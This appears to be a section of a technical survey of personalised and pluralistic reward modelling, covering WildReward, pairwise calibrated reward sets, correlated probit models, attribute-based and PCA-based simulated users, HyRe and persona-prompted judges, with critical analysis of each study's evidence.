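### Feedback from ordinary use

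People who use an assistant every day could supply far more feedback than paid participants, without answering any extra questions. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for this feedback in how users replied to answers in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, since a user who writes "that's wrong" has in effect rated the answer.

In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. At that rate, 30 replies from one person would contain about five opinions, nearly all of them negative.

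The team had a language model sort replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral ones, which left 186,000 rated answers. The reward model predicts the probability that an answer reaches each level, and its score is the expected level. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 86.0 on the original RewardBench and matched 62.5% of the human votes in PPE, which is typical of public reward models.

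The number of users mattered as well as the amount of feedback. The team built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on more users did better at every size, as the bound for reward-feature models suggests it would. But more users probably also bring more varied questions, which could explain some of the improvement. The test, RM-Bench, consists mostly of pairs with a right answer, so the result shows that diverse users improve a shared reward model, not that the model learned how their tastes differ. WildReward couldn't have learned those differences because it gives everyone the same reward function.

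Complaints are also hard to interpret. Users often object when an assistant refuses a dangerous request, and the team reversed such ratings if a language model judged the refusal to be correct. The correction affected only 572 examples, but without it the smaller reward model's accuracy on requests that an assistant should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The correction is sensible for a shared reward model, but in a personal one it overrules what the user said they wanted, and a developer would have to decide when that is justified.

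### Noise, ambiguity and privacy

A few choices can easily suggest a preference the user doesn't have. If someone who doesn't care about length makes ten choices, there is about a 5% chance that they will pick the shorter answer at least eight times, and the same chance that they will pick the longer one that often. If a system considers 32 unrelated features, at least one will show a pattern this strong for about 98% of users who care about none of them. PReF's penalty on large weights reduces this problem because it takes more evidence to move a weight far from zero, but it also slows the learning of real preferences.

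Consistent choices can be ambiguous too. If the answers a person picks are both shorter and warmer than the ones they reject, either property could be the reason. PReF can separate the two by selecting which questions to ask, but feedback from ordinary use is limited to the answers the assistant happened to give.

PRISM's scores also add noise. Kirk and colleagues note that rating answers on a slider is harder than choosing between two, and that people use the scale differently. Ryan and colleagues therefore dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%.

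People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any method can predict their choices. If people are as consistent when they compare single answers as *PRISM-X* participants were when they ranked assistants, a perfect model of each person would score around 79%. In that case, personalisation could improve on the 64% that an ordinary reward model achieved on PRISM by up to 15 points, rather than 36. Current methods have not captured most of those 15 points.

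Greater accuracy would also bring risks. Ryan et al. and Barreto et al. warn that an assistant fitted to one person may tell them what they want to hear and reinforce their existing views.

Keeping track of who made each choice also creates privacy risks. PRISM's participants discussed religion, abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The team replaced names with IDs, checked the conversations for personal details and banned attempts to identify anyone, but acknowledges that risks remain. New users of a reward-feature model could face less risk, because their weights can be fitted on their own devices without sending their choices to the developer. The raters whose choices are used to learn the shared features don't have that protection, because the first stage needs all their choices in one place.

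## Sets of reward functions learned from anonymous disagreement

Most preference datasets don't show who made each choice, so a developer can't use them to fit a reward function to one person. But if several raters judged the same pair of answers, the votes still show how the raters split. A developer can then train a set of reward functions that split the same way.

### What the individual votes showed

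Until 2024, public preference datasets usually gave one label per pair, from a single rater or a majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual votes behind two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

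The researchers sorted samples of these divided pairs by apparent cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
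| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the assistant can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. The researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). Still, errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements, so most of them seem to involve contested pairs.

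Ordinary reward models barely distinguish divided pairs from the rest. In principle, a model that learns from every vote should give a smaller lead to the winner of a divided pair. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on all its votes, then recorded the average probability that each gave to its own preferred answer:

| Training labels | Pairs with agreement | Divided pairs |
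|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79% | 80% |
| Every vote | 67% | 66% |

Training on every vote made the model less confident whether or not people disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on every vote was slightly less confident about divided pairs, at 68% compared with 72%.

The answers contain some clues about which pairs divide people. The team also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. Given one pair that people disagreed on and one that they agreed on, the best of these models identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

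*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that people's ratings often form separate clusters, which an average and a spread can't describe. But even a perfect distribution of ratings for each answer wouldn't show whether the people who like one answer also like another. A set of complete reward functions can show this because each function scores every answer.

### Matching the split on every pair

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, proposes that for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions in the set that score one answer higher should match the share of people who prefer that answer.

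Suppose the set has k reward functions, r₁ to r_k, with weights α₁ to α_k that are never negative and sum to 1. For a prompt x and answers y and y′, the set's share for y is

p̂ = α₁·v₁ + α₂·v₂ + … + α_k·v_k

where vⱼ is 1 if rⱼ(x, y) is greater than rⱼ(x, y′), and 0 otherwise. Let p* be the share of people who prefer y. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

where E averages over prompts and over pairs of answers from a base policy.

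Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the set has ten functions with equal weights:

| Functions that prefer A | Set's share for A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.09 |

A single reward function has to score one of the answers highest, so its error here is at least 0.09. Calibration depends only on which answer each function scores highest, so the functions' scales don't matter.

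The same ten functions must also match the split in people's preferences on every other pair. If 40% of people prefer C to D, four of the ten must score C above D, but the definition doesn't specify which four.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could show users several answers, let them choose a reward function, or pick one at random for each request. Picking at random sometimes gives the minority the answer it prefers, but it pleases fewer users overall. On the 70/30 pair, giving everyone A pleases 70% of users, while picking at random pleases 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% on average.

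### How few functions are enough

For any ε, some set of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated, no matter how many people there are. Halpern and colleagues prove this by drawing k people at random and giving their reward functions equal weights. On a pair where a share p* prefers y, the expected squared error is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one possible draw must have an error no larger than the average.

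Ten functions are therefore enough for an ε of 0.025, or a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to 10 points takes at most 25 functions, and reducing it to 5 points takes at most 100. These errors are averages, so a set can still be far off on some pairs.

The theorem shows only that such a set exists. For eight answers to one prompt, some set of 29 functions matches all 28 splits exactly. But the team proves that no algorithm can find exact sets efficiently as the number of answers grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

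A calibrated set could also include extreme functions that most people would reject. Another theorem limits the total weight of functions that disagree with people much more often than the best possible function does. This limit is weak when people are divided. For example, if the majority averages 75% of the votes, the best function disagrees with 25% of votes and the worst with 75%. In that case, the theorem never guarantees that these outliers have less than half the weight.

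### Training the functions one at a time

The team's practical method trains reward models one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones. The first model learns from the vote shares. Suppose 70% of the votes on a pair are for A, which the data list first, and the first model also prefers A. The set's share for A is then 100%, so the remaining error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The second model learns to predict this error instead of the vote share. Its probability of preferring A can't be negative, so training pushes that probability towards 0, which means preferring B.

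The method then resets the weights to fit the votes as well as possible. On this pair alone, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 match the votes exactly. But if the two models also disagree on a pair that splits 90 to 10, those weights leave a squared error of at least 0.04 on that pair, so adding more models can help.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight models, all starting from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. In PersonalLLM, the ten public reward models served as the raters. The last column gives the average of the published Kendall's tau values between the trained models.

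| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.15 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.20 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.40 |

On held-out prompts, sets of only two to four models had lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

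That comparison is easy to win on divided data. Take two reward functions that disagree on every pair and give them equal weight. Their share is always 50%, so they contain no information about what people prefer. If a share p of raters votes with the majority, their squared error is (p − 0.5)², compared with (1 − p)² for a single function that always sides with the majority. The difference is

(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p

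The two opposed functions therefore beat the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is for MultiPref and, by a small margin, for HelpSteer2. The average majority for Reddit summaries is 84%, so the result there is much better evidence that the method learned something about people's preferences.

The trained models differ from one another most on the datasets with the most disagreement. But noise also lowers tau, and later models may partly learn chance patterns in who voted. In one example the team selected, the answers the models scored highest for "Is the bible based upon facts?" were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. One was a single plain sentence, which some readers would surely prefer.

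### Testing public reward models in the same way

A researcher could apply the same criterion to a panel of public reward models without training anything. Each model scores both answers in each pair, and the researcher compares the share of models that score an answer higher with the share of people who prefer it. If nine of ten models give the higher score to an answer that 70% of people prefer, the squared error is 0.04.

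*Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets have several human votes per pair, but MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries would all work. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses another, HelpSteer3, with about 20,000 pairs.

A few votes give only a rough estimate of how a population divides. Estimating from n votes raises the measured error by p*(1 − p*)/n on average, even for a perfectly calibrated panel. On a 70/30 pair with four votes, this adds 0.0525. The increase is the same for every panel, so it doesn't bias comparisons between them. To estimate a panel's true error, the researcher can subtract s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from the measured error for each pair, where s is the observed vote share.

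The theorem about small sets implies that ten people drawn at random would have an expected error of at most 0.025. Ten public reward models with a larger error would represent the population's splits less well than ten random people typically would. The researcher should also report results for contested pairs separately, because a panel can look well calibrated just by agreeing on consensus pairs.

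No published study seems to have run this test. The PersonalLLM experiment is not such a test, because public reward models supplied the votes and the trained set only had to imitate them.

### Two populations with the same splits

Even a panel that passed this test perfectly might not contain anyone's actual combination of tastes. Suppose 100 people choose between a short and a long answer to a medical question, then between a warm and a formal draft of a cover letter. Here are two populations that divide identically on both pairs:

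| Preferred answers | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short and warm | 60 | 30 |
| Short and formal | 10 | 40 |
| Long and warm | 0 | 30 |
| Long and formal | 30 | 0 |
| Total who prefer short | 70 | 70 |
| Total who prefer warm | 60 | 60 |

A set of ten reward functions with the same mix of preferences as Population 1 is also perfectly calibrated to Population 2. Three of the ten would score long, formal answers highest, though nobody in Population 2 prefers such answers.

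Everyone who picks the long answer also wants a formal letter in Population 1, but a warm one in Population 2. If an assistant had learned the wrong population and used it for personalisation, it would choose the wrong letter style for every user who picks the long answer, even though its reward functions matched the votes on both pairs. More voters wouldn't help, because the splits would stay the same. A random ID linking each person's two choices would be enough to tell the populations apart.

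Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to find any set that matches the splits, not to recover the real mix of preferences.

### Choosing the best of three

For answers to the same prompt, a different question can reveal some of the missing links without identifying anyone. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a correlated probit model. It assumes that people's rewards for a group of answers follow a joint normal distribution. Each answer has an average reward μ and a variance σ², and every two answers have a covariance, which is positive if people who like one tend to like the other. The share who prefer A to B is then

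P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB))

where σ_AB is the covariance and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

Each pair of answers gives only one number, the split between them, which depends on their averages, variances and covariance. If all the answers have the same average, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the covariances. The team proves more generally that, for three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances produce the same splits on every pair.

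Suppose people planning a day in Rome choose among a food market, a street-food tour and a museum visit. All three options have the same average and variance.

| How tastes go together | Every pair | Market is best | Street food is best | Museum is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The two food plans correlate at 0.9 | 50–50 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% |

In the second population, food lovers split their votes between two similar plans, so the museum wins more often. This pattern shows up when people pick the best of three options but not when they compare options in pairs.

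Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and covariances, apart from shifts and rescalings that never affect a choice. They first work out the share of people who rank three answers in each possible order. For example, the share who rank A above B above C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share whose favourite of the three is B. The shares for the six orders determine the normal distribution for those three answers. They then combine the distributions for overlapping groups of three into one distribution for all the answers.

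The number of choices the method needs grows with the square of the number of answers, which is close to the best possible. But the proven bound includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the share of people who rank any three answers in any given order. Three answers can be ranked in six orders, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound therefore shows how the number of choices grows, but it is too large to help plan a study.

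The tests on real data used people's preferences among sushi, jokes and films from Netflix and MovieLens, not among language model answers. Each method received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items that person preferred. The baseline was a logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options and makes the same predictions for everyone.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
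|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, equal averages, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Sushi, everyone ranked every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, films with at least 100,000 ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% |

The probit model trained on pairs did worse than the logit in all 16 tests on real data, as one might expect, since its correlations are guesses. The one trained on best-of-three choices matched the logit to the nearest point in 14 tests, scored two points higher in one and one point lower in another. The team explains that some items in these datasets are more popular overall, so knowing a person's tastes adds little. Answers that people disagree about might leave more room for improvement, but nobody has shown this.

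Correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. The logit model's best two types of sushi were both tuna, while the best-of-three probit model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which some people like and others dislike. More people then found their favourite on the menu. An assistant that offers two or three answers also has to choose a set for people with different tastes.

Best-of-three choices are enough only because the model assumes a normal distribution. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one ranking four answers A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. If the groups instead rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, their combined choices among any two or three answers split the same way as before. The two cases can be distinguished only by rankings of all four answers. In the paper's artificial tests with three or four groups, a model trained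 on pairs identified which group a choice came from no better than chance.

Best-of-three choices also cannot show how tastes on one prompt relate to tastes on another. Nobody can choose among a medical answer and two cover letters, so the two populations in the earlier example would still look identical.

### Disagreement, indecision and indifference

Pairwise calibration also assumes that everyone has a firm preference on every pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous votes can't test this assumption. A 50–50 split could come from any of three populations:

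| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their own earlier choice | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody cares, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A calibrated set looks the same in all three populations, with half its functions scoring one answer higher and half the other. Those functions correspond to people with lasting preferences only in the first population, so personalising the answer would bring no benefit in the other two.

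The wavering can also hide how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues note that even the average reward across users can't be learned from anonymous choices. In the earlier example of 100 raters split 60 to 40, the raters' average lead for A is 0.59, but their pooled votes imply a lead of only 0.36.

Asking some raters the same question twice separates the first population from the other two, provided the raters don't remember their first choice. Adding a "no preference" option separates the second from the third. Neither remedy requires knowing who the raters are, and a developer could use both on a small sample of pairs and collect ordinary votes for the rest. Saravanan and colleagues have tested them only on artificial data.

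## Reward functions built from prompts, attributes and rules

Collecting several votes per pair, or several choices per person, takes time and money. Researchers can avoid this by simulating users. They can write a rule for what each user likes, combine scores from an existing model, or tell a language model whose tastes to adopt. This gives them some control over how the users differ, but they need a reason to think that real people differ in the same way.

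### Users who care only about length

Shirali and colleagues tested their methods on three types of simulated user whose rewards depend only on the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer. One type prefers a high total, one a low total and one a medium total. The researchers took pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH dataset and discarded the original labels. For each pair, they picked one of the three types at random and sampled that type's choice from the Bradley–Terry model. This gave them 160,800 labelled pairs for training and 17,104 for testing.

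The team wrote the rewards themselves, so they could compare a trained model with the true rewards, which is impossible with human choices alone. An ordinary reward model trained on the anonymous choices agreed with the average of the three rewards on 89.6% of test pairs. For a second model, the team drew choices from all three types until all three agreed, and trained only on the agreed choice. This model reached 93.9% and beat the first with all five random seeds.

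Unanimous choices help because the three types' odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one type picks A over B are exp(lead), where the lead is A's reward minus B's for that type, so the odds that all three pick A, compared with all three picking B, are exp(3 × average lead). A developer can therefore recover the average lead from unanimous choices, but not from pooled ones. With real raters, the developer would need one of each type to judge every pair, and would have to discard every pair on which they disagreed.

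Known rewards can also expose errors that are invisible in real data. Shirali and colleagues give this example with summaries of three lengths:

| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Likes medium | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

None of the three types likes the medium summary much, and it has the lowest average reward. But two types mildly prefer it to the short one, and two mildly prefer it to the long one, so it wins 50.3% of votes against each. A reward model trained on the pooled votes ranks it first.

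These tastes are precisely defined but crude. A user who likes length prefers a long false answer to a short correct one. The rule also counts the prompt's tokens, so if the third type's ideal total is 250, that user wants a 200-token answer to a 50-token question and a 50-token answer to a 200-token question, which is not how people behave. The 13-property users in Barreto and colleagues' tests are more varied, but their preferences don't depend on whether an answer is true either.

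### Users made from attribute scores

ArmoRM, the model that labelled most of the first Skywork dataset, could be used to build more sensible simulated users. It predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity, and combines them into a single score (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). The team took an existing reward model built on Llama 3 8B, kept its network fixed, and fitted one new layer to ratings from eight datasets. A small second network sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt, so safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem.

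A researcher can ignore that second network and choose the weights directly, with one list of weights per user. Here are two users who judge the same two answers to a question about headaches:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Nina's reward (weights 1, 0) | Omar's reward (weights 1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with every caveat | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Two lines | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

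Nina prefers the long answer and Omar prefers the short one. Both value helpfulness equally, but Omar's negative weight on the verbosity rating gives shorter answers a higher score. Putting a negative weight on this rating is safer than putting one on a whole reward model, as long as the rating measures only length.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses ArmoRM in a similar way. It trains a small Llama model on preferences derived from equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM's 19 ratings. It then tests the model on five ratings, including three that were not used in training and represent unseen preferences. Those three are less new if they correlate closely with the ratings used in training.

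### Why attribute scores move together

Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. Some of this correlation is reasonable, since longer answers often contain more help. Some probably comes from the raters, because a judge who is impressed by length may raise every rating. The model's design may also contribute, because all 19 ratings are weighted sums of the same network features, which come from a model that had learned to give one overall score.

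Correlated ratings produce correlated users, even when the users' weights look different. Let w and v be two users' lists of weights, and let Σ be the correlation matrix of the ratings, each rescaled to a variance of 1. The correlation between the users' rewards is

corr = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Suppose one user weights two ratings at 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. If the ratings are uncorrelated, the users' rewards correlate at 0.72. If the ratings correlate at 0.8, the users' rewards correlate at 0.97, so the two users have almost the same preferences.

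Wang and colleagues correct for length by subtracting some of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity

Each rating gets its own λ, chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If two ratings each correlate with verbosity at 0.8 and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.64 before the correction and at 0 after it. But the correction is fitted only to UltraFeedback, and it removes only what verbosity explains. Ratings of honesty and correctness, for example, may still correlate for other reasons.

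Once two ratings are uncorrelated, a researcher can build users with any correlation. Let s and t be uncorrelated ratings with a variance of 1, and let c be the correlation that the researcher wants:

first user = s
second user = c × s + √(1 − c²) × t

For a correlation of 0.6, the second user's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the ratings are jointly normal, these two users agree on about 70% of pairs. Repeating an experiment with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would show how much its result depends on how similar the users are.

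### Directions from principal component analysis

The attributes don't have to have names. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract them from ordinary comparisons and call the result Decomposed Reward Models. The recipe has three steps:

1. Run each chosen and rejected answer through a fixed network, which turns it into a list of a few thousand numbers, φ(x, y).
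2. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list to get a difference, z.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the differences. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on.

Each direction w defines a reward function, w·φ(x, y). A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters gives 2,048 directions, and the team uses the first 100. Across the 550,000 pairs used to compute the directions, the differences in reward under any two of them are uncorrelated, a property that ArmoRM's ratings lack.

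However, the directions contain very little information about what people like. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, and principal component analysis treats the two almost identically. It therefore finds ways that answers differ, whether or not anyone cares about them. It also doesn't show which end of a direction is better, so the team has to consider both w and −w.

Luo and colleagues simulate a user by weighting each direction according to its loss on a few labelled pairs, with higher loss giving a lower weight. They tested this on pairs that differ in qualities such as humour or scientific rigour. The table shows accuracy with the 2-billion-parameter network.

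| Quality | Ordinary reward model | Best single direction of 100 | 100 directions, weighted with 5 pairs | 100 random directions, weighted with 5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 71.3% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 87.1% | 78.2% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 90.7% |
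| All five | 71.4% | 73.5% | 90.0% | 84.8% |

The third column overstates how well the method works, because the team chose each best-scoring direction using the test itself. With about 80 pairs per quality, the best of 100 directions with chance-level accuracy would score around 64%. The 96.4% for humour is still far higher than luck would explain.

The last column matters more because it shows that random directions, chosen without the analysis, produce 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained over the ordinary model. With a larger Llama network, the better of two kinds of random direction produced 3.1 of the 8.7 points gained. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having many different directions and a few labelled pairs to weight them.

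The named qualities also overlap, even though the directions are uncorrelated. One direction was the best for humour and tied for the best for user-friendliness, and another was the best for both storytelling and creativity. The weights fitted for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for creativity, and at −0.35 with those for scientific rigour. A user who likes jokes and a user who likes stories would therefore have nearly the same preferences here, which may or may not be true of real people.

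The main drawback for simulating users is that nobody knows what most of the directions mean. The team did not examine each one, and warns that some could capture harmful preferences. On RewardBench, the first direction scored 73.5%, about the same as the ordinary reward model, and none of the other 99 scored higher. A researcher who picks a direction at random may get a simulated user who prefers bad answers.

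### Separate datasets and separate heads

Training reward models on different data is a more direct way to make them disagree. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one reward model on Anthropic's pairs about helpfulness and another on its pairs about harmlessness. They compared these two with HyRe, a method that needs less compute and puts 100 small scoring layers, or heads, on a single network.

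| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| 100 heads, reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| 100 heads, reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |

Each specialised model does worse than guessing on the other's pairs, and their accuracies imply that they agree on at most 59% of either set. Few panels of public reward models contain a disagreement that strong. But the two datasets record different goals rather than different kinds of people, since nearly everyone wants an assistant that is both helpful and harmless. A simulated user that reliably prefers the more harmful answer is therefore a poor stand-in for any real user.

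*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reweighting the questions in existing benchmarks could make them rank language models as a particular group of users would. For the users' rankings, the researchers had reward models score thousands of language models' answers to 541 prompts. They represented different preferences with reward models associated with different datasets, using HelpSteer, which has human ratings, for helpfulness and UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, for honesty.

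Their results suggest that the choice of reward model can matter more than the preference it is meant to represent. Among language models with at least 70 billion parameters, the reweighted questions reproduced 78% of the pairwise orderings in ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking and 77% of those in its honesty ranking. They reproduced only 62% of the orderings in a helpfulness ranking from a small reward model built on GPT-2. This evidence is indirect, because the percentages measure how easy each ranking is to reproduce rather than how far the reward models agree. ArmoRM also learned from eight datasets at once, so using it for both preferences weakens the link between a preference and a dataset.

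HyRe's heads all learn from the same choices. To keep them from becoming identical, Lee and colleagues add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head during training. To fit a new user, they count each head's mistakes on a few of that user's choices and set

weight of head k ∝ exp(−number of mistakes by head k)

If three heads make zero, one and three mistakes on five pairs, their weights are 70%, 26% and 4%. The 100 heads add 0.03% to the size of the network, and reweighting them adds less than 1% to the computation.

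The gains are modest where the base model is already good. On RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.4 alone. With heads added, it scored 87.1 when the heads counted equally, 88.5 after five labelled pairs per subset and 89.7 after ten. Reweighting cannot produce a preference that none of the heads captures. In the table's harmlessness column, it raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while training on the right data gave 73.3%.

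The heads seem to vary more in some set-ups than in others. When Luo and colleagues tried the same type of ensemble on their five qualities, it scored 72.1%, barely above the ordinary model's 71.4%. The result was the same to three decimal places whichever five pairs they used to set the weights, so the heads must have been nearly identical. Lee and colleagues used a strong random component and got heads that differed more. In both studies, the heads differ because of random starting points, like the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues retrained with new seeds. As simulated users, they would represent noise more than taste until someone's real choices were used to select the heads that happen to fit.

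### A hundred versions of one prompt

Language models can supply reward functions without any training. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether many imperfect judges could together represent a user whom none of them matches. They prove that competition between AI providers in a market can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned provider would, if the user's utility function (the value the user puts on each outcome) is close to a non-negative combination of the providers' utility functions.

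The condition is that non-negative weights w₁ to w_k and a constant c exist for which

user's utility ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c

where U₁ to U_k are the providers' utility functions. Imagine a user who values three films at 4, 2 and 3. One judge gives them 5, 2 and 2, and another gives them 3, 2 and 4. The second judge even has a different favourite, but the average of the two is exactly 4, 2 and 3, because their errors cancel.

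To see whether this happens in practice, the team wrote a prompt telling GPT-4.1 mini to judge moral scenarios as an everyday person with common sense. Its scores for 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a public dataset, served as the user's utility. GPT-4.1 then rephrased the prompt in 100 ways, and the team used each version to score the same scenarios. In a second experiment, the team used 100 versions of a prompt describing an average film viewer to rate films from MovieLens, and took the average rating by real people as the user's utility.

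The team found the best non-negative weights on four-fifths of the items and measured the squared error on the rest. With all 100 versions, the error was about 52% lower than the best single version's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 gave nearly the same reductions, 52% and 71%. Equal weights did much worse, and on MovieLens they were worse than the best single version. Only about 18 of the 100 versions received any weight on ETHICS, and about 26 on MovieLens.

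The ETHICS result is less impressive than it sounds, because the user was the same language model given the original prompt. Combining paraphrases of that prompt to recover the original may do little more than average out the effects of wording. The team got similar results with versions of six characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, but one of the six, an "everyday intuitionist", was close to the original prompt.

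MovieLens uses real ratings, but they are averages over many people. Squared error can also fall without improving any prediction of which film a user prefers. For example, a judge who rates three films 5, 1 and 3 ranks them in the same order as a user who rates them 4, 2 and 3, so correcting the judge's ratings would reduce the error but leave the order the same.

Only the third experiment involves individuals. It uses real Americans' answers to OpinionQA's survey questions, with nine language models as the judges. The best non-negative combination again had a lower error than the best single model. But squared error favors hedged predictions. On a question with four options, spreading the prediction evenly gives an error of 0.75, while naming one option with certainty and being right half the time gives an average error of 1. A mixture of nine models is naturally more spread out than one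 model, so some of its advantage may come from hedging rather than from fitting the person better.

The team also used a lot of information about the user to fit the weights. On ETHICS, it used 800 scored scenarios, far more than any customer would provide. The experiments therefore show that a suitable combination often exists, but not that a developer could find it from ten choices.

The same test would suit a panel of public reward models. For PersonalLLM, one could regress a real person's ratings on the ten models' scores, allowing no negative weights, to see how closely any of its simulated users could match that person.

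### Judges who are told whose tastes to adopt

A persona-prompted judge relies on a description of the person, without any fitting. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) tested this approach on news headlines. A language model wrote 30 candidate headlines for an article, each in a particular author's style. A judge, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, received a description of the author and compared the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament.

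The judge agreed with the reference choices 49.9% of the time, which is about chance. The winning headlines scored 0.157 on average, compared with 0.155 for a random pick. A reward model trained on each author's own history raised the score to 0.179 and took 0.05 seconds per article instead of 1.63.

This test used no human preferences. The reference choices and the scores both come from ROUGE, which counts how many words a candidate shares with the author's own headline. Two good headlines in the author's style can share very different numbers of words with the original, and Zhang and He acknowledge that a small change in a short text can change the score a lot. The trained reward model also had an advantage because it had learned to predict ROUGE. The result shows that the judge couldn't guess which words the author would use, but not that it couldn't recognise what the author would like.

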